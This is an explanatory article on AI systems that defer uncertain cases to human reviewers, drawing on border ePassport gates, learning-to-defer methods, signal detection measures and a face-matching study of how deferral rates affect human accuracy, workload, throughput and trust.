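# When AI systems defer decisions to people: effects on human performance and trust

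## What it means for an AI to defer a decision

An AI system that defers decides some cases itself and passes the rest, undecided, to a person. Automated passport gates work roughly like this, and researchers have tried the same approach on chest X-rays, wildlife photographs and pictures of galaxies. The approach is appealing because the system handles most of the easy cases, leaving people more time for those where their judgement might help. Whether it works depends partly on the system and partly on what people do with the cases they receive.

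When a traveller arriving in Britain uses an ePassport gate, the gate reads the chip in her passport, photographs her face and compares the photograph with the image on the chip. It also checks the document, searches government watchlists and checks for attempts to fool the camera. According to *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021*, a report by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, the gate opens only if traveller and document pass every test. If her passport photo is nine years old and she has changed a good deal since, the comparison may be inconclusive. The gate then stays shut, and an officer at a nearby desk looks at her and her passport and decides. The UK government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists a changed appearance among the common reasons why the gates send people to an officer, though most travellers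 pass straight through.

In practice, gates also refer travellers who have nothing wrong with their faces or passports. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) found that the gates at Luton and Stansted airports referred many such travellers because of out-of-date immigration records. Officers at the desks had face-recognition equipment for detecting impostors, but the inspectors did not see anyone use it at any of the three airports they visited. Neal suggests this may be because officers who mostly receive clerical problems have little reason to use it.

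### Four ways to share the work

A border agency could use the same face-comparison software in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to the uncertain pair of faces | Who holds the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The system calls it a match or a mismatch, however close the score | The system, on every case |
| Advice on every case | The system shows the officer its answer, and the officer decides | The person, on every case |
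| Deferral | The system leaves it undecided, and the officer decides | The system on the cases it keeps, the person on the cases it defers |
| Abstention | The system shows no advice, and the officer decides, as on every other pair | The person, on every case |

Deferral and abstention are easy to confuse because in both, the officer judges the uncertain pairs of faces without an answer from the system. They differ in who judges the clear pairs. The officer still does so under abstention, with the system's advice on display, while under deferral the system decides alone. If it wrongly clears an impostor with a high score, the officer at the desk has no chance to catch the mistake. The system's decision can also carry legal force. ICIBI notes that a visitor from the European Economic Area automatically receives permission to enter the UK on walking through the gate.

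"The system holds the final decision" slightly overstates the role of the British gates, because a monitoring officer watches them on a screen and has some power to intervene. But Neal also found officers doing this job for three hours at a stretch, when the recommended stretch is one hour, so their monitoring probably does not amount to a second decision on every traveller.

Researchers have run experiments on all the arrangements that involve a person. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, studied how advice from a face-recognition system affects a person who then judges the same pair of faces. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, studied something close to abstention. The person decides every case, and a policy determines when to show them extra information, such as a model's prediction. The policy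 withholds the prediction when showing it would not help the person enough, rather than when the model is unsure.

The terms used in the literature don't match the table exactly. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses "selective prediction" as an umbrella term. It covers models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold, and also "learning to defer", where developers train the model on data about how accurate people are. "Abstain" sometimes involves no person at all. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which is about ranking and recommendation systems, abstaining often means falling back on a default ranking or withholding an automated intervention. At the UK border, too, a case that one automatic check leaves open can go to another before any person sees it. In October 2026 the UK began introducing gates that need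 only a photograph of the traveller. According to *Contactless EGates* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a traveller who needs further checks may have to put a passport on the reader or go to an officer.

### Joint accuracy

The deferral rate, r, is the share of all cases that the AI passes to a person. Coverage, c, is the share it decides itself, so c = 1 − r. The deferred set is the collection of cases that reach the person (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, call it the "rejection set"). Joint accuracy is the share of all cases that the AI and the person, between them, decide correctly:

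joint accuracy = (1 − r) × (AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + r × (person's accuracy on the cases it defers)

Suppose a gate handles 1,000 travellers, defers 100 of them to an officer, and decides 99% of the other 900 correctly. If the officer decides 90% of the deferred cases correctly, joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.981, or 19 errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) gives 70–80% as the typical accuracy of people matching unfamiliar faces. If the officer's accuracy is 80%, the top of that range, joint accuracy falls to 0.971, or 29 errors. Even a flawless officer would leave nine errors, because the gate makes those on travellers it doesn't defer.

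When an AI defers very few decisions, the person's accuracy has little effect on joint accuracy. Bondi and colleagues studied an AI that sorts pictures from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by nearby movement, into those with an animal and those without. They chose a deferral rate of about 1%. The AI's accuracy was 0.978 on the pictures it kept and would have been 0.577 on the ones it deferred. By the formula, joint accuracy would be about 0.978 if people got every deferred picture right and about 0.973 if they decided by coin toss, a difference of half a percentage point. To learn how well people perform, one has to look at their accuracy on the deferred pictures separately.

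The expected loss under abstention can also be written as a weighted sum. Giacchetta and colleagues use one term for cases where the person sees the extra information and another for cases where they don't. The person makes the decision in both kinds of cases, whereas under deferral the machine makes it in one of them.

### Discrimination, or d′

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, depends both on how well an officer can tell an impostor from a genuine traveller and on which way the officer leans when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that a person forms a noisy impression of each case, such as how different two faces look, and compares it with a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the impressions from the two kinds of case are, regardless of where the person sets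 the cut-off.

To calculate it, count a "hit" when the officer stops an impostor and a "false alarm" when the officer stops a genuine traveller. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Zero means that the officer can't tell the two kinds apart. Here are three imaginary officers, each of whom judges 100 impostors and 100 genuine travellers:

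| Officer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.7 |
| B | 95 | 48 | 73.5% | 1.7 |
| C | 74 | 26 | 74% | 1.3 |

A has the highest accuracy, and B and C are tied. Their d′ scores show that A and B are equally good at telling faces apart and that C is worse. B is less accurate than A only because B is much more suspicious.

This matters more for deferral than for most tasks, because a deferral policy changes the mix of cases a person sees. If the deferred set has nine genuine travellers for every impostor, officer B's accuracy is about 56%. If the mix is reversed, it is about 91%, even though B's eyesight and cut-off haven't changed. Officer A scores 80% either way. A study that compares people's accuracy under two deferral policies, and neither checks the mix nor reports d′, can therefore report an effect of deferral that comes only from the difference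 in mix. The simple formula for d′ assumes that the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. It gives no finite value when someone scores every possible hit or no false alarms, so researchers apply a small correction in those cases.

"Sensitivity" has two meanings in research on deferral. In signal detection work it is another name for d′. In medicine it means the true-positive rate, the share of people with a disease whom a test catches, which in the table is the hit rate alone. Officer B is by far the most sensitive of the three in the medical sense but ties with A in the signal detection sense. Bondi and colleagues use the medical sense in an appendix about animals in photographs. *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task* (Salehi, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) reports sensitivity alongside workload, throughput and trust, and in face-matching experiments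 the word usually means d′.

### Throughput, workload and trust

The main commercial reason to defer only some cases is throughput, the number of cases decided in a given time, but the gain is easy to overstate. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their 1% deferral rate would leave people about 1,000 camera-trap pictures a month to look at, out of roughly 109,000, and that this would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure assumes that every picture takes ten seconds, but they also say that an easy picture takes about one second. Since the pictures that people no longer have to look at are the easy ones, the job without AI would take roughly 33 hours. Deferral would therefore save about nine-tenths of the time, although it removes 99% of the pictures.

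For the same reason, the number of cases is a poor measure of workload, meaning how demanding the job feels. An officer who sees a tenth of the travellers, all of them difficult cases, could well find the day harder. Researchers usually measure workload by asking people directly, often with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

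The evidence on deferral is hard to interpret without distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is a person's stated belief that they can depend on the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output, measured by how often they follow it. An officer might rate the software poorly but still follow it on nearly every pair because the queue is long. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong.

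How often a person agrees with a system is a bad measure of reliance. If an officer and a system are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 82% of pairs without either influencing the other. Hua (2023), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, instead tracked whether people changed their identification decision, which is much closer to measuring reliance.

Deferral makes reliance even odder, because there is often no AI answer to follow on a deferred case. The officer knows only that the gate didn't open. An officer who thinks "the machine wouldn't clear her, so something must be wrong" is relying on the system, even though it produced no answer about her identity.

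### Deciding a deferred case and deciding it alone

To forecast joint accuracy, a designer must estimate how accurate the person will be on the deferred cases. The person's average accuracy on all cases will be too high an estimate if the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people. Their past accuracy on exactly the cases the system would defer is a better estimate, but using it assumes that people decide those cases the same way once an AI is deferring cases to them. According to Bondi and colleagues, earlier research either made that assumption or modelled the person as an ideal utility maximiser. They give the example of a deferral system that its developers evaluated on historical labels from people who did not know they were part of a human-AI team.

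The experiments test whether a person decides a deferred case as well as they would have decided it alone. Deferral could make the person's decisions worse or better. Pesenti and colleagues describe an airport screener who receives only the luggage scans that a model defers. Most of these show pointed but harmless objects, so the screener gets into the habit of dismissing anything pointed and may then miss a similar object that is dangerous. The same screener might never have picked up the habit if they had checked all the luggage. On the other hand, someone who knows that the machine couldn't settle a case may look at it for longer.

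To separate these possibilities, a study needs to have some people judge cases as deferrals and others judge the same cases with no AI involved. If it compares deferred cases with ordinary ones instead, people could be less accurate on the deferred cases entirely because those cases are harder.

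## How a system decides which cases to defer

A deferral rule can use the model's confidence alone or combine it with an estimate of how well a person would do on each case. The estimate is harder to get because it requires collecting people's answers first. Without it, a system can easily give people cases that it would have decided better itself.

### Rules that use only the model's confidence

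The classic rule comes from Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. Mozannar and Sontag summarise the usual version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. For example, if a wrong decision by a border gate costs £100 and sending a traveller to the desk costs £5, c is 0.05, and the gate should decide only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right.

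Chow's rule applies the same penalty, c, to every deferred case. This is reasonable if the officer at the desk never makes mistakes, or makes them equally often with every kind of traveller. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove in *Predict Responsibly* that this kind of rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is constant.

It is often hard to put a number on c, the penalty for deferring a case. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot handing control back to a driver. In their version of selective prediction, the user sets a maximum error rate instead. The procedure takes a trained classifier and a sample of cases with known answers, and sorts the cases by the classifier's confidence. It then searches for the confidence threshold that lets the classifier answer as many cases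 as possible while keeping its error rate on them within the target. A safety margin allows for chance variation in the sample, so the true error rate exceeds the target only with a small probability, which the user also chooses.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier got about 6.5% of the photographs wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 96% of the test photographs and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and got 0.9% wrong.

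Moving from the looser target to the stricter one defers another 17% of the photographs. These figures imply that the classifier would have got about 77% of those extra photographs right. Deferring them improves joint accuracy only if people do better than that on the same photographs, which the method does not test.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pose the problem. A designer can set a maximum error rate and maximise coverage (the share of cases the system decides itself), as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate. Setting the coverage suits an organisation that already knows how many reviewers it has.

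### Comparing the model with the person

When a model has low confidence in a case, a person may still do no better. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is very inaccurate on the kind without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide them.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) chose which cases to defer by comparing the predicted error rates of doctors and an algorithm on each case. They trained one network to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and another to predict where that diagnosis would be wrong. A third predicted where doctors would disagree with each other, as a stand-in for doctors' mistakes. They then gave doctors the photographs on which the doctors' predicted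 error rate was lowest relative to the algorithm's. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm alone on about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

Part of the gain came from choosing the cases well. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so doctors could not improve on it there. The rest came from using the time this saved doctors for extra gradings of the remaining photographs, which is the familiar benefit of a second opinion. Raghu and colleagues calculated the result from gradings that doctors had already made, so no doctor actually worked with the system.

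Ranking the photographs by the actual error rates produced much larger gains, but no real system could know those rates in advance. The difficult part is therefore predicting who will be wrong on which case.

### The basic condition

For a given case, let e_AI be the probability that the AI decides it wrongly and e_P the probability that the person does. An error again costs 1, and k is the cost of one review in the same units. If the AI keeps the case, the expected cost is e_AI. If it defers, the expected cost is e_P + k. The total cost of a policy is the sum over all cases, so the cheapest policy picks the cheaper option on each one:

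defer when e_P + k < e_AI

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for reviews that have no cost and note that a review cost is easy to add. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when e_P + k is a constant, c, across all cases. If some errors are worse than others, as when missing an impostor is worse than delaying a genuine traveller, the argument still works with expected losses in place of error probabilities.

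Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in three bands:

| Band | Cases | AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | AI's errors | Person's errors | Errors prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 99% | 90% | 8 | 80 | −0.09 |
| B | 150 | 80% | 85% | 30 | 22.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 50 | 55% | 75% | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0.20 |

The person is most useful in band C because the AI's accuracy drops much more there than theirs does. This holds even though the person is less accurate than the AI overall and least accurate in band C.

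The next table gives the results of four policies. The last two columns show the total cost of reviews and errors, one for cheap reviews and one for expensive ones.

| Deferred | Reviews | Errors | Joint accuracy | Total cost, k = 0.02 | Total cost, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.5 | 93.95% | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| C | 50 | 50.5 | 94.95% | 51.5 | 55.5 |
| B and C | 200 | 43 | 95.7% | 47 | 63 |
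| Everything | 1,000 | 115 | 88.5% | 135 | 215 |

Deferring both B and C gives the highest joint accuracy, but a review prevents 0.2 errors in C and only 0.05 in B. If the cost of a review, k, is below 0.05, both bands are worth deferring. If k is between 0.05 and 0.2, only C is worth deferring, and above 0.2, neither is. At k = 0.1, deferring both bands is worse value than having no reviewers, even though it is the most accurate policy.

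A confidence threshold would select the same bands here, because the AI's accuracy and its advantage over the person fall together. But if the person were right only half the time in band C, a 70% threshold would still defer those 50 cases, and joint accuracy would drop because the person would make 25 errors where the AI would make 22.5. A rule that compares the two error rates would leave those cases with the AI.

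### When there are too few reviewers

Organisations often can't review every case that meets the condition. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer cap the deferral rate to reflect the limited time people have. Under a cap, the best policy ranks cases by how much review would reduce errors, then defers from the top of the list until it reaches the cap. With room for 100 reviews in the example, the system should defer all 50 cases in C and 50 of those in B, for a joint accuracy of 95.2%. Deferring 100 cases from B instead would give 94.45%.

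The same ranking shows how much adding a reviewer would help. If people can review only 30 cases, each additional review goes to band C and prevents an average of 0.2 errors. Once all the cases in band C are being reviewed, each additional review prevents only 0.05 errors. Beyond 200 reviews, further reviews add errors.

Designers can easily go past that point if they treat the cap as a quota. Pesenti and colleagues describe the standard practice of choosing a target coverage and then finding the threshold that produces it on a held-out sample. In the example, a coverage target of 70% would defer all of B and C plus 100 easy cases from A, on which the person makes more mistakes than the AI. Joint accuracy would be 94.8%, slightly lower than if only the 50 cases in C were deferred, and the person would have to review six times as many cases.

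A cap on the deferral rate limits deferrals only on average. An airport desk that can handle a tenth of the day's travellers may still have a long queue when one flight brings in forty deferred travellers at once.

### Training the model and the rule together

Raghu and colleagues trained their diagnostic network without considering who would review its cases. Learning to defer instead trains the classifier for the accuracy it and the person achieve together, so it can trade accuracy on cases the person handles well for accuracy on the others.

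Mozannar and Sontag use a toy example to show the advantage of training a classifier together with its deferral rule. A population consists of two groups, and a human expert is always right about the larger one. The classifier can only separate two answers with a straight line. If its developers train it on everybody, the line works for neither group. If they train it together with the deferral rule, the rule sends the larger group to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one, which it can do well.

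Their method adds "defer" to the list of labels that a network can choose. Each training case comes with the right answer and the person's answer, and training minimises

loss = −log q(right answer) − [person was right] × log q(defer)

Here q is the network's score for an option, and the scores add up to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always raises the score for the right answer, but raises the score for "defer" only on cases the person got right.

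Suppose the person is right with probability a on some kind of case, and the best label is right with probability p. The loss is lowest when that label scores p/(1 + a) and "defer" scores a/(1 + a). The network picks the option with the higher score, so it defers when a is at least p. This is the same as the basic condition with free reviews. In band C of the example, the label would score 0.55/1.75 = 0.31 and "defer" would score 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, so the network defers. In band A, the label would score 0.52 and "defer" 0.47, so the network answers the case itself.

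A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would reach those scores, but simpler models may not. Mozannar and colleagues built a case in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could work together perfectly, but the earlier training methods all failed to find a good pair. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably find such pairs unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They offer an exact search that works on moderately sized datasets and a new loss function for larger ones.

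How much joint training helps probably depends on the model. Mozannar and Sontag expect larger gains when data or model capacity is limited, since a powerful network with plenty of data sacrifices less accuracy on one group to do well on another. Joint training also makes the classifier dependent on the expert. In the toy example, if the expert is unavailable, the classifier is of little use for most of the population.

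A system can be trained to defer with fairness as well as accuracy in mind. Madras and colleagues add a fairness term to the loss so that the model defers less often on cases from a group the reviewer is biased against. They tested this with simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

### Overconfident scores

Chow's rule and comparing confidence both treat the model's score as a probability. Among cases scored 0.95, the model should be right on 95%, a property called calibration. Raghu and colleagues describe deep neural networks as notoriously poorly calibrated.

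Suppose the AI in the example gives every case in band B a score of 0.95, though it gets only 80% of them right. With a threshold of 0.9, Chow's rule defers none of them. Comparing the AI's confidence with the person's also leads to no deferrals, because 0.95 is higher than 0.85. The AI then makes 30 errors where the person would have made 22.5, and hiring more reviewers doesn't help because the cases never reach them.

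Selective prediction is less vulnerable to inflated scores. It sets its threshold by counting errors on labelled cases, so inflated scores raise the threshold but do no harm if they still put the cases in the right order. Raghu and colleagues needed real probabilities to compare with the doctors' error rates, so they had to correct their network's scores first.

Scores that rank cases in the wrong order are harder to fix. Suppose ten impostors wear masks so good that the gate gives them higher scores than any genuine traveller. A correction that lowers all high scores would still leave theirs the highest, so a threshold could catch them only by deferring everyone. Rabanser (2025) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors.

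The choice of confidence score can greatly affect the ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by letting the classifier answer the 60% of cases that each score ranked highest. The error rate was 10% when the score was the network's top output, and more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied across repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

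Even a good ranking and a well-chosen threshold can fail if the cases change. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. New cameras at the gates, or a different mix of travellers in the summer, would break that assumption.

### Several reviewers and little data about them

Most organisations have more than one reviewer. To extend the basic condition to them, the system adds expected error and review cost for each person and gives the case to whoever has the lowest total, including the AI. Suppose a junior officer has the accuracy in the table and costs 0.02 per review, while a senior officer costs 0.1 and is right 92% of the time in band B and 90% in band C. Band B should go to the junior (0.17, against 0.18 for the senior and 0.20 for the AI) and band C to the senior (0.20, against 0.27 for the junior and 0.45 for the AI).

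The system now needs error estimates for every reviewer, including new ones, and these are difficult to get. Mozannar and colleagues point out that training data for deferral are expensive even for a single person, because each case needs both a true answer and a human one. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) had already designed ways to choose which cases to show a person so that a system could learn about that person from as few answers as possible.

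Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, address the two problems together. Their method uses a few of each expert's past answers to predict whether that expert would be right on each of the other training images, then trains the deferral system on these predictions as if they were real answers. On CIFAR-10, with 100 real answers per expert, their two best versions reached a joint accuracy of about 89%, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. About 50 answers per expert were enough to close most of the gap to a system trained on complete data, even for experts who were not included in training.

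These results are encouraging but come from an easy setting. The ten experts were simulations, each always right on eight of the ten categories and always wrong on the other two. Real people are less consistent, and Ramgolam and colleagues say that noise in the small initial sample can do disproportionate damage. They also used a deliberately weak classifier, because a strong one would have left the experts little to do on CIFAR-10.

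When the experts were set up to be right on only two categories, joint accuracy was 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points lower than the classifier's alone, depending on the version. A correct deferral rule would never cause this drop, because it could stop deferring, but a system that misestimates its reviewers' accuracy can perform worse with them than without them.

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) reduces the data needed in another way, by sorting people into groups that make similar mistakes, such as mistaking horses for deer. A new person labels a small test set, and the system matches them to a group. The person then labels every case and a model corrects the labels, so this isn't deferral, but a deferral system could estimate a new reviewer's errors in the same way.

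### The fixed-accuracy assumption

The standard rules all assume that a person's accuracy on a given case does not depend on the deferral policy. In the three-band example, the person was right on 75% of band C whether the AI deferred 50 cases or all 1,000. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and colleagues as a "fixed predictor". Selective prediction leaves the person out of its calculations, but anyone who uses its output to forecast joint accuracy has to make the same assumption.

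The general framework in Raghu and colleagues' paper is a partial exception, because it lets a person's error rate on a case vary with the effort spent on it, but not with which other cases the person sees or what they know about the AI. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, say that most existing systems still treat people's behaviour as fixed, though a few recent rules, including their own, allow for fatigue and other changes over time.

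Even a small error in this assumption can matter. Deferring band B is worthwhile only because the person is five percentage points more accurate there than the AI. If receiving only difficult cases made the person five points less accurate, the 150 reviews would not reduce errors. If knowing that the AI had deferred a case made the person more careful and five points more accurate, the reviews would prevent twice as many errors. In band C, the person is 20 points more accurate than the AI, so deferral could remain worthwhile after a larger drop. A policy might shift people's accuracy by this much in several ways. For example, these rules can fill the deferred set with mostly one kind of case.

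The usual tests of deferral rules can't detect such a shift, because they use either answers that people gave beforehand, as in the study by Raghu and colleagues, or simulated experts, as in the study by Ramgolam and colleagues.

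## A security-screening task with different deferral rates

In 2021, Salehi and colleagues at Arizona State University tested whether a deferral policy changes how people perform. They built a face-matching task around an automated face-verification system, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and varied how often the system deferred to people. They were interested in settings such as security screening, where ethical and legal considerations require a person to decide some cases.

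Higher deferral rates were associated with higher sensitivity and workload, but lower throughput and trust in the AI. The study's abstract gives these directions without effect sizes, and it does not list the deferral rates, participants or questionnaires. On a seven-point scale, for example, the fall in trust could have been 0.1 points or 2 points.

A later experiment by several of the same researchers gives some idea of how such a task works. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested 146 US airport security officers on a simulated face-verification system called Facewise. The officers did much the same job as participants in the deferral study, but this experiment did not test deferral because Facewise gave advice on every pair of faces.

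### Throughput and workload

The fall in throughput is the least surprising result, because every deferred pair takes up a person's time. The officers who used Facewise took 11 to 13 seconds per pair on average. If a person takes 12 seconds per pair and the system answers instantly, together they can process 3,000 pairs an hour at a deferral rate of 10%, but only 600 at 50%.

The loss would probably be smaller at an airport, where the machine's part of the check also takes time. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), identity checks took 23 seconds on average in a US government test of the airport security agency's system. If each deferral added 12 seconds, raising the deferral rate from 10% to 50% would cut throughput from about 149 travellers an hour to about 124, a loss of 17%, compared with 80% in the first calculation.

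Workload could rise simply because participants had more pairs to judge. Each pair could also feel harder, perhaps because participants had less time to recover between decisions. A single workload rating for a whole session can't distinguish these two effects.

### What rose when sensitivity rose

"Sensitivity" here most likely means d′, its usual meaning in face-matching research. Salehi and colleagues' 2024 paper also describes face recognition as a "signal detection" task. If sensitivity meant the hit rate, participants could have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious.

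It is less clear whether the measure describes the person alone or the person and system together. If it describes them together, sensitivity could have risen without anyone behaving differently. The algorithm in Facewise was about 95% accurate on ordinary test data but only about 56% accurate on a challenging set of faces. Officers working with it averaged 75–77%. CAOE's *CHIMERAS*, an article from the research centre behind this work, acknowledges that some models in earlier studies performed worse than officers.

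If the 2021 system was similarly weak, each extra deferral moved a pair from the system to a more accurate person. For example, if the system is right 56% of the time, the person is right 76% of the time, and the system defers pairs at random, joint accuracy is 58% at a deferral rate of 10% and 66% at 50%. If the system were more accurate than the person, the same increase in deferrals would lower joint accuracy.

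If the measure covers only the person's decisions on deferred pairs, the mix of pairs could explain the increase. A system that defers its least certain pairs first adds easier ones as the deferral rate rises. In the earlier three-band example, the person's skill stays the same, but they are right on 75% of the deferred pairs when the system defers only band C, 82.5% when it defers B and C, and 88.5% when it defers everything.

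Participants may instead have decided every pair, with the system giving no advice on the "deferred" ones, which would make this an abstention study. The design of Facewise offers a hint of this, because it asks officers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Salehi and colleagues say they adopted that order because their 2021 work found it would increase accuracy. In an abstention study, more deferrals would mean fewer wrong machine answers to mislead people. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) notes that earlier research found that wrong labels from a machine draw people's attention away from the faces.

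All of these explanations are compatible with the assumption that a person's accuracy on an unaided case is fixed. But a higher deferral rate might also have made participants better at judging the same pairs, which would contradict that assumption. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that people often become complacent around AI and miss errors in its output. Someone who has to decide every second pair may stay more alert than someone who decides every twentieth. Researchers could test this by including a fixed set of pairs that everyone judges without an AI answer and comparing d′ on those pairs across deferral rates.

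### The trade-off

Salehi and colleagues conclude that designers need to weigh deferral rate, sensitivity, throughput and trust against one another. If extra reviews bring diminishing returns, as in the three-band example, raising the rate from 5% to 10% might be worthwhile even if raising it from 45% to 50% isn't. To decide where to stop, a designer needs to know how much each extra review improves discrimination, not just the direction of the effect.

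A fall in trust also may not be a drawback. It is sensible to trust a system less if it gets nearly half of the hard pairs wrong. The harm comes when people lose trust in a system that deserves it, and then ignore good answers or insist on rechecking everything.

### Why deferral might lower trust

The simplest explanation is that participants took deferrals as a sign of poor performance. Someone who expects a machine to check faces may conclude that it doesn't work well if it leaves half of them undecided. Erin Chiou, one of the researchers on the 2021 experiment, says in ASU News' *Trust, but verify* that trust is low when a technology's purpose, process or performance doesn't match people's expectations.

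A system that defers more often also gives people fewer chances to see it succeed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how people's estimates of an AI's accuracy go up when they see it succeed and down when they see it fail. Seeing fewer successes could therefore lower trust even among people who don't hold the deferrals against the system.

A rough calculation suggests that the two explanations predict effects of very different sizes. Imagine a participant who starts out as if they had already seen the system get 7 pairs right out of 10. They then see 100 pairs, and the system is right on 95% of those it answers. Their estimate of its reliability is the number of successes divided by the number of pairs they count:

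| Deferral rate | Estimate if deferrals don't count | Estimate if deferrals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 84% |
| 50% | 91% | 50% |

Seeing fewer successes barely changes this participant's estimate, but counting deferrals as failures lowers it sharply. A large fall in trust would therefore support the incompetence explanation. However, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* notes that real people's beliefs often lag behind a system's true performance, so missing successes might affect them more than they affect the imaginary participant.

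The missing-successes explanation also holds only if the system is fairly accurate and participants find out when it is right. If the system were right on only 56% of the pairs it answered, a participant who ignored deferrals would form a slightly higher estimate at the 50% deferral rate, because they would see fewer of its mistakes.

Participants may instead have resented the extra work. Workload rose as trust fell, and tired people might rate a system poorly on any question about it. However, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated work to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. This counts somewhat against that explanation, because it suggests that people don't mind simply receiving cases from an AI, though they may still mind receiving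 five times as many.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need a study in which the deferral rate, the amount of work and the number of visible successes did not all change together. They could give every participant 60 pairs to judge and have the system decide another 540 pairs for some participants and 60 for others. The deferral rates would be 10% and 50%, but everyone would do the same amount of work. If trust were still lower at 50%, resentment of extra work could not be the reason.

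Participants in the 10% group would still have more chances to see the system succeed. The researchers could deal with this by showing both groups the results for only 60 of the system's decisions, with the same number of mistakes, along with running counts of the pairs it had decided and deferred. Any remaining difference in trust would probably come from how participants interpreted the deferrals.

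A further experiment could test that interpretation by varying the reason given for a deferral. Some participants would hear that the system was unsure, and others that the deferral was a routine spot check. If deferrals lower trust because they look like incompetence, those presented as spot checks should lower it less. A third group given no reason would also be useful, since *Assistant or Actor* (2026) cites earlier work showing that trust depends on understanding how a system operates as well as on how reliable it seems.

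A deferral study might also find an effect on trust with one questionnaire and miss it with another. The officers used a version of Facewise with either many explanatory features or few, then filled in two trust questionnaires, both scored from 1 to 7. On the first, which includes negative statements such as "The system looks deceptive", the version with more features scored significantly higher, 4.62 against 4.18. On the second, the scores were 4.26 and 4.00, a difference that chance could easily explain.

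The second questionnaire has separate questions about a system's performance, process and purpose, which could help identify the cause. If deferrals look like incompetence, the performance scores should fall most. If people feel that the system exists to make work for them, the purpose scores might fall instead.

Even a large fall in these scores might change behaviour only a little. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) analysed 392 trials in which people rated their trust in an AI and chose whether to delegate a task fully, verify the AI's work or reject its help. People who gave higher ratings tended to delegate more, but in 79.3% of the high-trust trials, people still verified the AI's work or rejected its help. A deferral study therefore needs to measure reliance as well as trust.

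### How far the result reaches

The 2021 result comes from a laboratory task, and the differences between such tasks and real checkpoints could affect each outcome differently. Cohen and colleagues argue that researchers can't realistically or ethically recreate the sense of risk in high-stakes work. The 2024 experiment tried to create some sense of risk by telling officers that a previous agent had failed at the assignment and been demoted. That may have made them more careful, but nobody's flight or safety depended on their answers.

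The short session is a bigger problem for measuring trust than for measuring accuracy. The Facewise task took about 30 minutes, roughly as long as an officer's usual turn at checking documents, but trust can keep changing over months of use. An officer might at first distrust a system that defers often and later learn that its deferrals are sensible, or might become fed up with it over time.

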